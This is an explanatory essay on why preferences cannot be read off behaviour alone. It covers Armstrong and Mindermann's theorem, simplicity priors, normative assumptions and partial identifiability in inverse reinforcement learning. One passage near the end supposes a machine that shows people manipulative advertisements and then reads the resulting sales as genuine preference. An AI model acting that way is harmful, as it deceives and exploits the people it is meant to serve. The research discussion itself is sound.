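A reasoner with abundant evidence about people would avoid most of the limits described so far, but it would still have to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of evidence about behaviour is enough to separate the two. They argue that their no-free-lunch theorem, unlike most, still applies when the reasoner favours simple explanations.

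### One habit, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do, for example so that a robot can learn a task by watching an expert. Many of these methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people's mistakes are often systematic, so a method that allows only for random slips might infer that a man who loses his keys every week likes losing them.

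Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person wants, expressed as a score for each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The result is the policy, a list of what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine is given the whole policy, so it can already predict every action and only has to find the planner and reward that produced the policy.

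Suppose that Mira always takes tea when she can choose between tea and coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit.

| Planner | Reward | What Mira takes | What she would like to be served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the highest score | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lowest score | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the scores are | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea | Either |

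Watching Mira for longer does not settle what she wants. If she pays an extra euro for tea, perhaps she values the tea more than the euro, or perhaps she is anti-rational, choosing what she wants least, and would prefer to keep the euro. Both explanations also fit her saying that she likes tea, since speaking is another action.

The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy always meets this condition. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of another of Hume's arguments, that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

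Acting on such ignorance can do harm. If tea is worth 1 to Mira and coffee −1, serving her coffee is a loss of 2 points compared with serving tea. A machine that cannot tell this case from its opposite can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an average loss of 1 point in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the greatest possible loss.

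### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

An obvious remedy is a simplicity prior over pairs, which would favour the pair that the shortest program can output. Armstrong and Mindermann first show that no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, since applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. They then build three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, by adding very little to the policy:

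- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1.

In the second pair, all Mira wants is to do whatever she does. Suppose that her policy takes a million bits to describe and that converting between policy and pair, in either direction, takes at most 100. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest pair.

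Every sensible pair also has a counterpart in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. In Mira's case, "take the max; tea 1, coffee 0" and "take the min; tea 0, coffee 1" are the same length, so a simplicity prior might well give them the same probability.

Other measures of simplicity do not remove the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because a planner that just follows the policy takes about as long to run as the policy. Preferring only a simple reward favors the first degenerate pair, which has the simplest possible reward, while preferring only a simple planner favors the second, whose planner is very simple. Even if the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, a pair could meet this requirement by using the first degenerate solution in some situations and the second in the others.

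These results still allow the intended pair, the one people would consider reasonable, to be the simplest. Two hundred bits is little compared with a million, but a simplicity prior would still overwhelmingly favour a pair that was 200 bits shorter than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and they give arguments for this but no proof.

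The first argument is that a reasonable account of someone's mistakes is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the first two contain no mistakes and in the third every action is a mistake.

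They also argue that the details of how we interpret behaviour depend on who is judging. Researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in some famous puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have tried for centuries to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, without success.

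### Could simplicity be enough after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2019 that these arguments only show that the intended pair is complex, as expected, since people are complex. For simplicity to fail, the intended pair must be more complex than the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour. Perhaps that program consists of a set of wants and an imperfect way of pursuing them. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair and be slightly longer than it.

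He added that the same reasoning would count against relying on simplicity in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. One degenerate explanation has empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

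Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that splitting the policy into wants and mistakes is an extra step. He compared the intended pair of wants and mistakes to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, one of the person's behaviour and one mapping their mistakes. If the pictures are at least partly independent, the file must be longer than one that contains only the first. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong has to show. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the wants, the second picture adds almost nothing to the file's length. Armstrong responded that nobody has found a simple way to get from the first picture to the second.

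That is weak evidence, because nobody has a short program for human behaviour to examine. Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains open, but he did not believe the alternative either. He expected the shortest description of a person to have many parts that do not divide neatly into wants and ways of pursuing them, so people would have to debate which parts a machine should serve.

His objection is less effective against the mirror image. He points out that one can reverse the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and this does no harm in physics, because the reversed theory makes the same predictions. In Mira's case, however, the two explanations would lead us to give her different drinks. Even if the mirror image took five more bits to write down, the odds against it would be only 32 to 1, and in another programming language it might be shorter.

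Simplicity can still help to choose among ordinary explanations. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously. This person may really care and have a separate excuse for each lapse, or may just want to look generous. Many people would prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, without ever considering that the person might be anti-rational.

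### Adding assumptions about people

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

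A single assumption, such as "people usually like the drinks they choose", would settle Mira's case. Armstrong later said that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that other pairs, almost as bad, would take their place. For example, a planner might be rational on weekdays and ignore the reward at weekends. He expected that anyone who ruled out all such pairs one at a time would end up defining the intended pair by hand.

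Another possibility is to examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the betting and decides the hand. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his confidence and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell which it was, but only if they knew what each variable stood for, which would be hard to work out in a brain.

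How much designers have to add also depends on what the machine has already learned. Armstrong has suggested that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A language model trained on human writing could probably interpret that instruction. A machine trained only on physics and engineering drawings could not, so its designers would have to spell out the assumptions.

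### What behaviour reveals once the planner is known

Later research has mostly assumed a particular planner and asked how much behaviour then reveals about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives exact answers for several planners, assuming unlimited data. One planner usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend on the actions' scores, and its behaviour still leaves two kinds of ambiguity about the reward.

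The first comes from rewards that cancel out. A walker who gains 5 points on stepping onto a bridge and loses 5 on stepping off will take the same routes as one who doesn't care about bridges, provided that every walk starts and ends on land. In general, one can add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ without changing the best behaviour. Here Φ is any function that gives each situation a number, and γ is the rate at which the person discounts later rewards. Over a whole sequence of moves, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point.

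The second kind concerns chance. Suppose a shop sells mystery boxes that contain a plant half the time and a book the other half, and Mira's choices show that a box is worth 5 points to her on average. The plant could be worth 10 and the book nothing, or the other way round. The difference doesn't matter while the boxes stay the same, but if the shop switches to plants only, the machine's estimate could be wrong by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where the machine learned, but cannot guarantee success in a different one.

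Economists have studied the same problem for decades, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, it takes twenty numbers to describe the behaviour, two per situation, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 100%. It takes thirty to describe the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the missing information is one number per situation, the function Φ.

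Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming the value of one action in each situation. Researchers studying readers of serial fiction, for example, assumed that giving up the story was worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still lead to wrong predictions elsewhere. One can always get a perfect fit by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If Mira takes tea 90% of the time, tea has a reward of −0.11 and coffee −2.30. This is a noisy version of the degenerate pair in which she wants to do whatever she does.

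Rawat and Rust also report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes the observer knows how the person plans. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem the planner is unknown, and observing the person in more environments does not help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds similar ambiguity when two players respond to each other, and aims only for a reward that would lead to nearly the same responses.

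No assumed planner is exactly right. For example, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas evidence from psychology suggests that they are especially impatient about short delays. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model led to smaller errors.

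Rough assumptions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. In another study, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their own serves by assuming the players wanted to win. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the researchers could not have derived it from the serves alone.

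### Predicting without knowing what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not limit prediction, because it assumes a machine that can already predict everything the person will do. All three explanations of Mira's habit predict tea. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong says that the purpose of assigning preferences to people is to find out what they want in order to satisfy them, not to predict them better.

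A machine needs to know much less about people to persuade them than to serve them. If a red packet makes shoppers buy more tea, an advertiser can use this without knowing whether they like red or are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine might show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that they really like the product. Their no-free-lunch theorem is a problem for machines that try to help people, but it doesn't protect people from machines that try to manipulate them.

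Wants do matter for prediction when the record of behaviour is incomplete. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over time, so past behaviour alone gives little indication of what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want and used the result to simulate other tax rates. Such a forecast could be inaccurate if the assumed planner is wrong.

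Beliefs can cause the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is mainly about AI systems, shows that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals how it thinks the world works, and that this limits predictions of what it will do when conditions change. Mira may drink tea every day because she prefers it, or because she believes the coffee machine is broken. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until someone tells her the machine works.
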